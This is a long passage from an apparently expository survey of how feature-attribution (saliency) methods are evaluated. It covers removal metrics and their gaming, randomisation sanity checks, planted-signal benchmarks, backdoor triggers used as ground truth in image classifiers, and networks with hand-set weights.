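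Suppose researchers settle these choices and agree on a metric. If the metric defines a good attribution, a computer can search for the attribution with the highest score. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone would instead invent an attribution method and hope it scores well.

For some metrics, no search is needed to find the attribution that scores highest. One metric correlates each word's score with the drop in output when that word alone is removed. Occlusion uses exactly those drops as its scores, so its correlation is always 1, the highest possible value. Anyone who doubts that this makes occlusion the best method must reject the metric as a definition of faithfulness.

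Zhou and Shah applied the idea to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, using a beam search like the one Edin and colleagues later used for normalisation. On single sentences from film reviews, the search scored 0.720, LIME 0.649, SHAP 0.578 and a random order 0.006. The search was also slightly faster than LIME.

Removal metrics may be subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen to a metric that was valid at first. Researchers may have found that high scores went with good explanations among the methods of the time, but that relationship may not hold for methods built to raise the score.

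Zhou and Shah checked whether their search had exploited a quirk of one formula. Their attributions did well on most of the other removal metrics they tried, and still scored best after random noise had shuffled the order of the words, which shows that it hadn't. But all of these tests remove words from the input to the same model, so they share any weakness in how that model responds to broken sentences. Results were more mixed when Zhou and Shah altered the training data so that they knew which words mattered.

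In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) apply the same reasoning to images, which have too many pixels for a beam search. They train a second network to draw the heatmap. Each training step chooses a random k, keeps the heatmap's k highest-ranked pixels, fills in the rest, and adjusts the second network to make the classifier more confident in its original answer. The insertion score is that confidence averaged over all values of k.

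Møller and colleagues also prove that the best possible ranking picks out the best set of pixels of every size, provided that each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition can easily fail. If x₁ is the best single feature but x₂ and x₃ are the best pair, no ranking can pick out both. They concede that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but point out that anyone who draws a single heatmap already assumes something like it.

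Ra-NEM had the best average score for insertion minus deletion across four classifiers, 0.494 compared with 0.422 for RISE. It took 4 milliseconds per image, while RISE took almost 13 seconds. Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16, probably because it predicts a good map for each new image instead of searching for one.

Møller and colleagues argue that their results generalise because Ra-NEM beat RISE and integrated gradients on one classifier with three replacements (zeros, blurring and noise). But they used the same three in training, so the comparison provides little evidence of how Ra-NEM would do with a fourth. They openly state their main premise, that faithfulness as these curves define it is desirable.

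### Reaching the same output by a different route

The pixels an attribution map selects can raise a classifier's confidence without showing how the classifier reached its original answer. Suppose a network labels a picture "tiger" if it detects either a tiger's face or stripes, and in the original photograph it detects only the face. An optimiser might find a scattering of pixels that the network detects as stripes when the rest of the image is filled with grey. The map would get a high insertion score, although stripes played no part in the original prediction.

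Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting and show that it happens in real networks. They searched directly for heatmaps with high insertion scores. On ImageNet photographs, these heatmaps scored 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing method they tested.

To find out how the network was producing its answers, they looked at its channels, the internal units that each detect some feature.

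1. Run the network on the intact photograph and switch off whichever channel lowers its confidence the most. Repeat until the confidence has halved.
2. With those channels still off, run the insertion test again.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the original one to get a ratio, ρ.

A low ρ means that the map's score depends on the channels behind the original prediction. For the existing methods in the main comparison, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46. For the optimised maps it was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50, so about four fifths of the score remained. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 barely affected any method, which confirms that the drop in score depends on which channels are switched off.

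Zhang and McMillan also ran the optimiser on a completely black image, targeting each of 999 labels in turn. On ResNet50, it succeeded for 97.1% of them. The test replaced removed pixels with the average colour, so the optimiser was in effect drawing a two-colour picture by choosing which pixels to keep black.

An optimised map correctly identifies which pixels are enough for the network to classify an image as "tiger" when the rest are grey, and the argument for maximising the score holds for that purpose. But people usually want to know why the network classified the intact photograph as "tiger", and the premise that the metric defines faithfulness is much less convincing for that question.

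Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed the same gap by modifying text classifiers to respond differently when words were missing. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one method's attributions from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and attributions for ordinary reviews stayed essentially the same. Random attributions for the modified model scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME's attributions scored for the original model.

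Zhang and McMillan's proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the optimisation that would push the network's internal activity further from its values on the intact photograph. Its strictest form reduced ρ to 0.36 on VGG16 and 0.42 on ResNet50, and success on black images to 0.1%. The insertion scores, 0.512 and 0.590, were still above those of the existing methods, but only slightly, so most of the optimiser's original advantage had come from rerouting.

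Zhang and McMillan didn't test Ra-NEM, which may be less vulnerable because it has to produce maps for photographs it hasn't seen, with several kinds of filling, and so has less opportunity to exploit one image. However, the maps they optimised for insertion had poor deletion scores, which could have served as a warning. Ra-NEM is trained with the kinds of filling used for both metrics, so a poor deletion score is less likely to reveal any exploitation.

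### Absurd maps that nobody can recognise

On ordinary photographs, people can also spot a bad map by looking at it. Zhang and McMillan's optimised maps were scattered specks. In all 100 that they checked, the largest connected patch held less than a quarter of the highest-scoring pixels. Anyone who saw such a map for a photograph of a dog would suspect a problem, however well the map scored on the removal metric.

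On a retinal photograph, the same specks might be fine blood vessels, or a texture that differs between men and women. An eye doctor would have only the high score to judge by. The breast scans without lesions already pose this problem, because they have no obvious place for a map to highlight. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had similar scores but produced noticeably different maps.

Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM may score well because its maps follow the central object, such as a dog, more closely than other methods' maps do. But the fact that a map closely follows the dog is a reason to trust it only if we already expect the classifier to rely on the dog.

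Researchers could run Zhang and McMillan's tests on the retina network, because neither switching off channels nor starting from a black image requires knowing which parts of the image the network should use. However, no value of ρ marks the point at which a map becomes unfaithful, and switching channels off can put the network in an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, a patch-masking version of the test gave the optimised maps about the same ratio as two established methods. On VGG16, one looser form of ClipGrad had an unremarkable ρ of 0.42 but produced the requested label from a black image 95% of the time.

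## Sanity checks that randomise the model or the labels

Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, so the methods that produce them might not depend on the network either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduces two tests for this. Both destroy what a network has learned and check whether the heatmaps change.

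### The two tests

The model randomisation test works on a finished network.

1. Compute a heatmap for an image.
2. Replace the weights in the output layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the network has no trained weights left.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

The data randomisation test compares heatmaps from two networks of the same design, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. The second network trains until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can only do this by memorising the training examples, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

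Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels in two maps when they are ranked by either their signed scores or the absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. A third measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. When they compared real heatmaps with pure noise, every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

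Neither test requires an opinion about where the network should look, because each compares one method's maps for two networks. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with random weights. Someone who knows nothing about bones can see that these maps don't show what the network learned.

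### Which methods passed

The main experiments used a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled an edge detector's output more than the other methods' maps did.

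An untrained network's gradients can show the outlines in an image because of the network's design. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions gave a positive result. In a uniform area, that pattern is the same everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At an outline, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

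Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) extends this explanation to LRP and two other methods that share a rule for passing scores backwards. In its experiments, the maps matched the input image more closely with random weights than with trained ones.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. A bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation of the attributions' absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

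The signs matter, for example, when a linear model takes a picture with 20 white pixels and 80 black ones as input. Gradient times input is exactly right for any linear model. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero whatever its weight. If random weights replace the trained ones, the white pixels still have the 20 largest absolute scores. The rank correlation between the two models' maps therefore averages 0.98 without signs, which looks like a bad failure, and 0 with signs. The method is correct for both models, but someone who looks only at which pixels are bright could still mistake the random model's map for the trained one's.

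### What a failure or a pass proves

The argument from a failed test to an unfaithful method has three premises:

1. The trained and randomised networks use the pixels differently.
2. A faithful method gives different scores to networks that use the pixels differently.
3. The similarity measure would register the difference.

If all three premises hold and the maps stay similar, the method is unfaithful. The white-pixel example breaks the third premise because removing the signs hides the difference.

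Passing a randomisation check proves much less than failing one. A program could turn a network's weights into a single number, use it to seed a random number generator, and fill the heatmap with the resulting noise. Any change to the weights would produce completely new noise, so the similarity between the heatmaps before and after the change would be about zero, and the program would pass even though its heatmaps are useless.

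A converse test, which changes the weights but not the function, catches this program. Doubling the weights and bias leading into a neuron that sets negative values to zero, and halving the weights leading out, leaves the network's function unchanged. A faithful attribution should also stay the same, but the program draws new noise. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies this idea to gradients with respect to a network's weights. It cites earlier work by Kindermans and colleagues, who found that some saliency maps changed when a constant shift in the input left the output unchanged.

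A method can pass both kinds of test and still give wrong attributions. For example, a method could compute the correct scores and then move each one to a different pixel, using the same fixed scramble every time. It would get the same rank correlation as the correct method at every stage of randomisation, because rank correlation depends only on how scores pair up between the two maps, and the scramble moves both scores in a pair to the same new pixel. It would also pass the converse test, because its scores change only when the correct scores do. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient.

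### Networks that respond to the same pixels

Whether the checks are even necessary depends on the first premise. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network might respond to the same pixels as a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a correct method could then produce similar maps for both. They designed tasks on which the trained network had to look somewhere in particular:

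- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for a network trained to name the shape, and the digit for a network trained to name the digit.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

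Plain gradients passed too, so Yona and Greenfeld think these tests give no reason to prefer them to guided backpropagation. They also worry that a check this easy to pass can't separate good methods from bad ones. Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failure reflects the combination of task, network and method, and doesn't show that the method ignores weights in general.

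Yona and Greenfeld judged a handful of maps by eye, which is reasonable because they had built the tasks and knew the answers. Their results refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but it still failed on Inception v3. The plain gradient is, by definition, the network's response to small changes in each pixel, and it changed almost completely when the weights changed. So the two networks responded differently, and guided backpropagation didn't show the difference. A map that is the same with and without training can't show what the training added, even if guided backpropagation measures something coarser, such as which region a network responds to, and both networks respond to the bird.

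The result can also depend on the network's design. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on three object detectors. The two methods scored equally on EfficientDet-D0, but on Faster R-CNN guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients scored 5. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at units that set negative values to zero, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The scores came from looking at 15 detections, and a method lost a point if the randomised detector's map highlighted only the object of interest. This brings back some of the judgement by eye that the original test avoided.

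### Noise and trained lower layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test conflicts with removal tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods on the randomisation test. When they replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than all three. They attribute the conflict to two faults in the randomisation test.

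One fault is that noise lowers the similarity between maps. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of the two maps in a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes this factor tiny. The gradients of deep networks look a lot like noise, so they have an advantage.

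Rank correlation and ordinary correlation can both be low even when only the noise in the maps changes. Suppose a method adds a fixed picture, which doesn't depend on the model, to noise that changes completely with the weights. If the noise has nine times the variance of the picture, the maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of only 0.1. The method would appear highly sensitive to the model, although the picture stayed the same.

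The other fault comes from starting the randomisation at the output. The network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, which is still trained, and g is the upper part, which is now random. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake in the photograph, then f can't either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore give the lake's surface a low score both before and after g is randomised.

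Strong signals from φ also tend to stay strong. Suppose a neuron in g has random weights and receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, with the strong ones ten times larger. When the strong signals make a positive contribution, the weak ones outweigh it only about 3% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. Randomising a single layer of ResNet-34 left its scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP maps barely changed, which is correct when the output barely changes.

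Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model should change its explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but can't rank the methods that pass.

Binder and several co-authors helped to invent LRP, one of the methods that the test puts at a disadvantage. Their mathematical arguments hold regardless, but the conflict with removal tests is weaker evidence because those tests have their own faults. The argument about lower layers applies only while some layers are still trained, so it can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when all the weights were random.

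### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair both faults. They first compared the original order of randomisation, which starts at the output layer, with the reverse order on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance as soon as they randomised one layer at either end, but the heatmaps changed more when they started at the input. This included the heatmaps of guided backpropagation and one version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected in the original order.

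Their Smooth test randomises layers starting from the input, and averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps. If the noise in the earlier example were independent from copy to copy, averaging would raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.85 and reveal the fixed picture. In the experiments, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did worse after averaging removed their noise, while guided backpropagation's results barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

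Their Efficient test doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of the scores after sorting them into 100 bins. Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly across the bins. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network is less certain of its answer, so the entropy of a faithful map should rise. Guided backpropagation scored above plain gradients on this test, reversing the original result.

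That reversal is weak evidence for guided backpropagation. A histogram doesn't show where the scores are, so q would be zero even if randomisation moved the same scores to entirely different pixels. Hedström and colleagues also included purely random heatmaps as a control, and in some settings these beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1, by whether its results stayed stable after small disturbances and changed after large ones. One of the two new tests beat the original in all 16 comparisons, though once by only 0.001, and no test scored above 0.74. Judged as pass or fail, every method passed, including guided backpropagation, because all the maps changed to some degree. Nobody has set a principled threshold for how much change is enough.

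### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares many common methods on 565 photographs after randomising every convolutional and linear layer. The table gives the rank correlation without signs, and then the correlation between edge directions. Values near zero mean that the map changed. LRP-ε is a common version of LRP, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling.

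| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013, 0.009 | 0.148, 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007, 0.069 | 0.020, 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207, 0.348 | 0.277, 0.424 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341, 0.457 | 0.250, 0.393 |
| LIME | 0.257, 0.864 | constant map |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075, 0.868 | constant map |

These numbers are consistent with the original verdict on gradients and Grad-CAM. LRP and integrated gradients retain some structure, but both multiply by the input, and the rank measure ignores signs. The white-pixel example shows that a correct method can score far above zero under those conditions, so LRP and integrated gradients don't clearly fail the check.

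LIME and KernelSHAP perform very poorly on VGG-16 by one measure and much better by the other. Both methods score patches of similar pixels. Software divides the image into these patches before the network processes it, so the edges between patches stay the same however the weights change. On ResNet-50, the random network's output no longer depended on the patches, and both methods correctly gave every patch the same score.

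The choice of measure also matters in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies a classifier for medical images, including retinal scans. After randomisation, the classifier's built-in maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which suggests almost no change, but the order of the patches was slightly reversed and the top tenth of patches overlapped hardly more than chance. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth maps with only positive scores. For example, (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) rank their two patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Maps from RISE and gradient attention rollout had even higher cosine similarity with their originals, though their rankings also deteriorated. The paper therefore treats those two methods' strong removal scores with caution.

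*Playing the Network Backward* also tests whether a method's internal calculation changes when its map doesn't. It describes LRP as many paths running back from the output to the pixels. After randomisation, the paths differed from the originals about as much as the paths of two unrelated random networks differ from each other, even where the maps stayed similar. So the weights did affect the calculation, but adding up the paths into one score per pixel removed the effect. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't make the map a better explanation, because users see only the map.

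None of this changes the original finding that guided backpropagation fails the sanity checks, which *Playing the Network Backward* didn't test it on. The theory of how guided backpropagation reconstructs images supports that finding, at least for networks with the units the method modifies.

Many researchers still use the checks in weak forms. Zhang and McMillan support their new method with a series of maps for one photograph of a sea lion, in which the animal's shape disappears before the fine edges do. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16. Binder and colleagues expect faithful maps to retain some structure in this case, and the paper cites their criticism and treats the result as one diagnostic among others. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and also shuffles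 the pixels of the test images to see whether the maps change. An edge detector would pass the shuffling test, since its output depends only on the pixels.

### Which comparisons the checks support

The strongest comparison is between a method's maps for a trained network and its maps for a completely random copy. If the maps are indistinguishable when their signs are kept, they can't help anyone debug that network. An engineer working on Inception v3 therefore has a good reason to choose Grad-CAM over guided backpropagation. They would need to repeat the test on EfficientDet-D0, where guided backpropagation behaves like the plain gradient.

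These checks can't rank the methods that pass them. On VGG-16, the gradient's rank correlation of 0.013 doesn't show that it is more faithful than KernelSHAP, at 0.075, because noise alone could account for the difference. A partial result, such as LRP's 0.341, requires examining what survived randomisation. It could be the signs, the patch boundaries or the outline of the input, and only some of these would indicate a fault in the method.

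An eye doctor could ask for this test on the retina network. If a heatmap looks the same after randomisation, the doctor should not take the highlighted blood vessels as something the network learned about men's and women's eyes. If the heatmap changes, the network may or may not use the vessels.

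## Planted signals with a known answer

To avoid guessing at the right attribution, researchers can build a model around a signal they chose and check whether an attribution method finds it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this informally when they trained a classifier on images of wolves in snow. The hard part is making sure that the model uses the signal, and designs differ mainly in how well they guarantee this.

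### Shuffled labels and a single mark

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital that does not. Most of the cancers come from the centre, so a network could diagnose cancer from the timestamp. But it could also ignore the timestamp and look at the tumours, and then a heatmap that does not highlight the timestamp would be correct. The same ambiguity had spoiled an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the label. Its designers assumed that a correct heatmap would highlight the background, but Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify them from the animals alone.

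They take photographs of two similar bird species, label each one by a coin toss, and add a mark, such as a watermark, to every photograph labelled 1. The birds no longer predict the label, so a network that doesn't use the mark will be right half the time on average. More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability r, a network that doesn't use the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r).

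Each pair of species had 200 test photographs. The chance of getting 190 of them, or 95%, right by guessing is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a network with 95% accuracy must use the mark. It must also use the mark on most of the photographs, because a network that uses it on a share q of them and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of q + (1 − q)/2, which reaches 95% only when q is 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of mark: a watermark, blurring around the edges, dimming in the centre, a stripe of altered colour and a stripe of noise. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured how much of the attribution fell in the region R where the mark could appear:

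$$\mathrm{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image.

This measure can give noisy methods low scores even when their maps show the mark clearly. Suppose the mark covers a tenth of the image, and a method gives the mark's pixels an average score of 5 and all other pixels a score of 1. Anyone looking at the map would see the mark, but its share is only 0.5/1.4, or 36%, because the small scores elsewhere add up. Other poor results are harder to explain this way. As a network learns to rely on the mark, the mark's share of the attribution should rise, but it rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also attributed more to bold watermarks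 than to faint ones, although people need more help with the faint ones.

The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence. Suppose a network outputs 1 if it finds a watermark and 0 otherwise. When it outputs 0, the right attribution is the region where the watermark would have been. But when LIME switches off patches of a photograph with no watermark, the output stays at 0, so every patch scores zero. SHAP can avoid this by comparing the photograph with the rest of the collection. Half of those photographs have a watermark, so the average output is ½ and the empty region gets a score of −½. The problem could easily arise with retinal images, since a network might classify an eye as a woman's because it lacks some feature of men's eyes.

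Zhou and colleagues also planted a signal in beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They trained a network with an attention layer, which gives each word a weight that some researchers treat as an attribution. The network was right over 97% of the time, but the articles received only 8.6% of the weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. One possible reason is that an earlier layer had already mixed each word with its neighbours, so the attention layer could get the information in an article from the word beside it. Even so, the weights would mislead anyone who used them to identify the important words.

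### Comparing two networks

A network trained on shuffled labels learns nothing about birds. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) instead kept meaningful labels and relied on the weaker but more easily established claim that an object matters more to one network than to another. Their benchmark, BAM, contains 100,000 pictures of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, pasted into scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

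When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. Nobody knows exactly how important a dog's pixels are to either network, but they clearly matter more to the object network, so a good method should give them a higher score there. Among the methods that produce heatmaps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the networks. Guided backpropagation's maps tended to stay similar, as they had when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights.

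In a second test, Yang and Kim compared the scene network's maps with and without the pasted object. The object should score lower than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and plain gradients produced this result most often.

For a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed the network's output. Most methods, though not Grad-CAM or plain gradients, still gave the dog's region a much higher score in over 80% of the pictures. Yang and Kim count these as false positives, but some may be correct. If the dog's ears raise the output by 2 and its nose lowers it by 2, the output stays the same even though the network uses both. They kept only the positive scores, so the ears and nose would not cancel out in the map.

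They also tried to control the dog's importance more finely by putting dogs in anywhere from one to all ten scene types. They expected the dog to matter less as it became more common. Removing the dog from a bamboo forest lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six types had dogs, but by at most 2 points when seven or more did. This is good evidence that the dog mattered more to the first group of networks than to the second, but not that its importance declined steadily within either group.

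Zhou and colleagues point out that the object and the background aren't fully separate in pictures like these, because the outline of a dog belongs to both. A network could recognise the dog from the shape of the gap it leaves in the background.

### Tetris pieces on generated backgrounds

Researchers who generate the whole image can control the background as well as the signal. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses small grey images containing T- and L-shaped Tetris pieces, and defines the class in four different ways.

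| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | Whether there is a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same, but with the shape multiplied by the background instead of added to it |
| Moving | Whether the image contains a T or an L, anywhere and in any of four orientations |
| Combined | Whether the T and the L, both always present, are both light, both dark, or one of each |

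In the combined task, neither shape predicts the class on its own. Each task came with three kinds of background: random noise, smoothed noise and real photographs. The background is unrelated to the class, just as shuffled labels are unrelated to their images, so a model can exceed 50% accuracy only by using the shapes. Clark and colleagues required models to reach at least 80%. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, they counted the positions of both shapes as correct in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

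They tested 16 attribution methods and found that none was best overall. They also included edge detectors and random maps as controls. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector called a Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on the moving and combined tasks. The filter has an advantage, since the shapes are the only sharp things in those images. Still, the result shows how far the attributions were from the answer key. (Clark and colleagues advise some caution about the moving task, where the shapes had to be unusually prominent for the models to learn it.)

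The answer key might be wrong about which pixels the models use. Smoothed noise is similar in neighbouring pixels, so a model can use the background next to a shape to cancel the noise on top of it, as in the earlier example of the engine microphone. Clark and colleagues treat attributions to those background pixels as errors, for the reasons given in the dispute over suppressors. The accuracies suggest that the models did cancel noise. In the linear task, the simplest model was 90% accurate on random noise and 100% accurate on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter on smoothed noise, with a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.03. If the model used pixels outside the shapes, a method that highlights them describes the model correctly but gets a lower score.

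A model can also use less than the answer key contains, because part of a shape may be enough to tell a T from an L. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their measures allows for it by scoring a map on the share of its attribution that falls on the shapes, much like the measure used on the bird photographs. A map therefore isn't marked down for leaving out part of a shape. But a method that highlights the background gets a low score even when the model does use the background.

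In *EXACT*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) present a prototype platform where researchers can upload a method's code, have it scored on hidden test images, and see it ranked on a leaderboard. All methods explain the same trained models, which makes their scores easier to compare. Besides the Tetris images, they plan to include scans of healthy brains with artificial lesions, where the task is to tell round lesions from irregular ones. They want the models to learn only the planted patterns, but say the models also use suppressors, and they cite the explanations as evidence. If the explanations are good evidence of what the models use, it is odd to mark them wrong for highlighting suppressors.

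### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. To plant one, researchers stamp the pattern on some training images and change those images' labels to the chosen answer. For example, a network may classify ordinary photographs normally but label any photograph with a yellow square in the corner as a tench, a kind of fish. Researchers can test whether the square caused an individual prediction by running the network on the same photograph with and without it. If adding the square changes the answer to "tench", the square is responsible. The network also keeps most of its ordinary abilities, which a network trained on shuffled labels never acquires.

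Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 networks and tested seven attribution methods on 100 photographs. They drew a box around the part of the image that each attribution map highlighted, restored the original pixels inside it, and checked whether the network returned to the correct label. The table shows the percentage of the time that it did, for five of the methods and a 40-pixel-wide square trigger in the corner.

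| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 45 | 79 | 73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 40 | 91 | 64 |
| Grad-CAM | 13 | 100 | 63 |
| Occlusion | 34 | 34 | 62 |
| LIME | 75 | 68 | 86 |

The results depended heavily on the network, even when the trigger's size and position were the same. Grad-CAM repaired every photograph for ResNet-50 and hardly any for VGG-16. Occlusion's success rate also depended on the trigger's position. With a 60-pixel trigger on VGG-16, it was 45% when the trigger was always in the corner and 9% when it could be anywhere. Lin and colleagues attribute this to occlusion's patch moving across the image in fixed steps, which may not line up with the trigger.

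Their conclusion that only LIME can reveal the whole trigger seems too strong. LIME had the highest repair rate for 8 of the 18 networks with a single trigger and 14 of the 18 with eight different triggers. But for the single-trigger networks, LIME's box and the trigger's had an average overlap (IoU) of only 0.31 to 0.57. A box that is too big can also produce a high repair rate. For a smaller trigger on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM repaired all the photographs with an average overlap of 0.16, and a box around the entire image would also have repaired them all. The comparison didn't include an edge detector, which would probably have highlighted the outline of a plain square.

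Even if a trigger always works, the network may not use every pixel of it. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a map highlighted nearly all of a small trigger, but the few pixels left after the repair still produced the wrong label. That network behaves like the "or" model from the section on removing features. If either half of the trigger is enough to produce the wrong label, occluding only one half with a small patch will correctly show no effect.

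Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that Lin and colleagues couldn't guarantee that only the trigger changed the prediction. Yang and colleagues train the network until the triggers work almost every time, while keeping its errors on ordinary images low. They then restore the individual pixels that a method ranks highest, without drawing a box. For a good method, this must lower the network's score for the planted answer and raise its score for the correct one. They require both because a method based on adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network, might lower the first score without identifying the trigger.

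This kind of test avoids much of the trouble removal metrics have with replacement values. The photograph without the trigger exists, so the evaluator can restore the original pixels instead of inventing a neutral substitute. Partly restored images still mix original and altered pixels, but Yang and colleagues argue that they stay close to familiar images because the triggers change so little.

Some of their triggers are invisible and differ from one image to the next. A person looking at the image can't tell where the signal is, just as an eye doctor can't tell which parts of a retinal photograph reveal the patient's sex. But the researchers have a record of every pixel they changed.

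### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue that planting a signal in the data can never fix the right answer completely. They trained a network on two images, one for each class. Each image had a shape in the centre and another near the edge, so an answer key based on the data would include both. The network classified both images correctly, and did so again when it saw only the edge shapes. With only the centre shapes, it was right half the time. It had ignored half of the planted signal despite its perfect accuracy. (A training set of two images makes this easy, so the experiment shows that it can happen and not how often it does.)

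To be certain what a network uses, Zhang and colleagues set its weights themselves. Their main network looks at patches of four different colours on a dark grey background, counts the pixels of each colour, and names the most common one. It is built from standard units, written ReLU, that set negative values to zero. These can be combined to test whether a whole number x is exactly N:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

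$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

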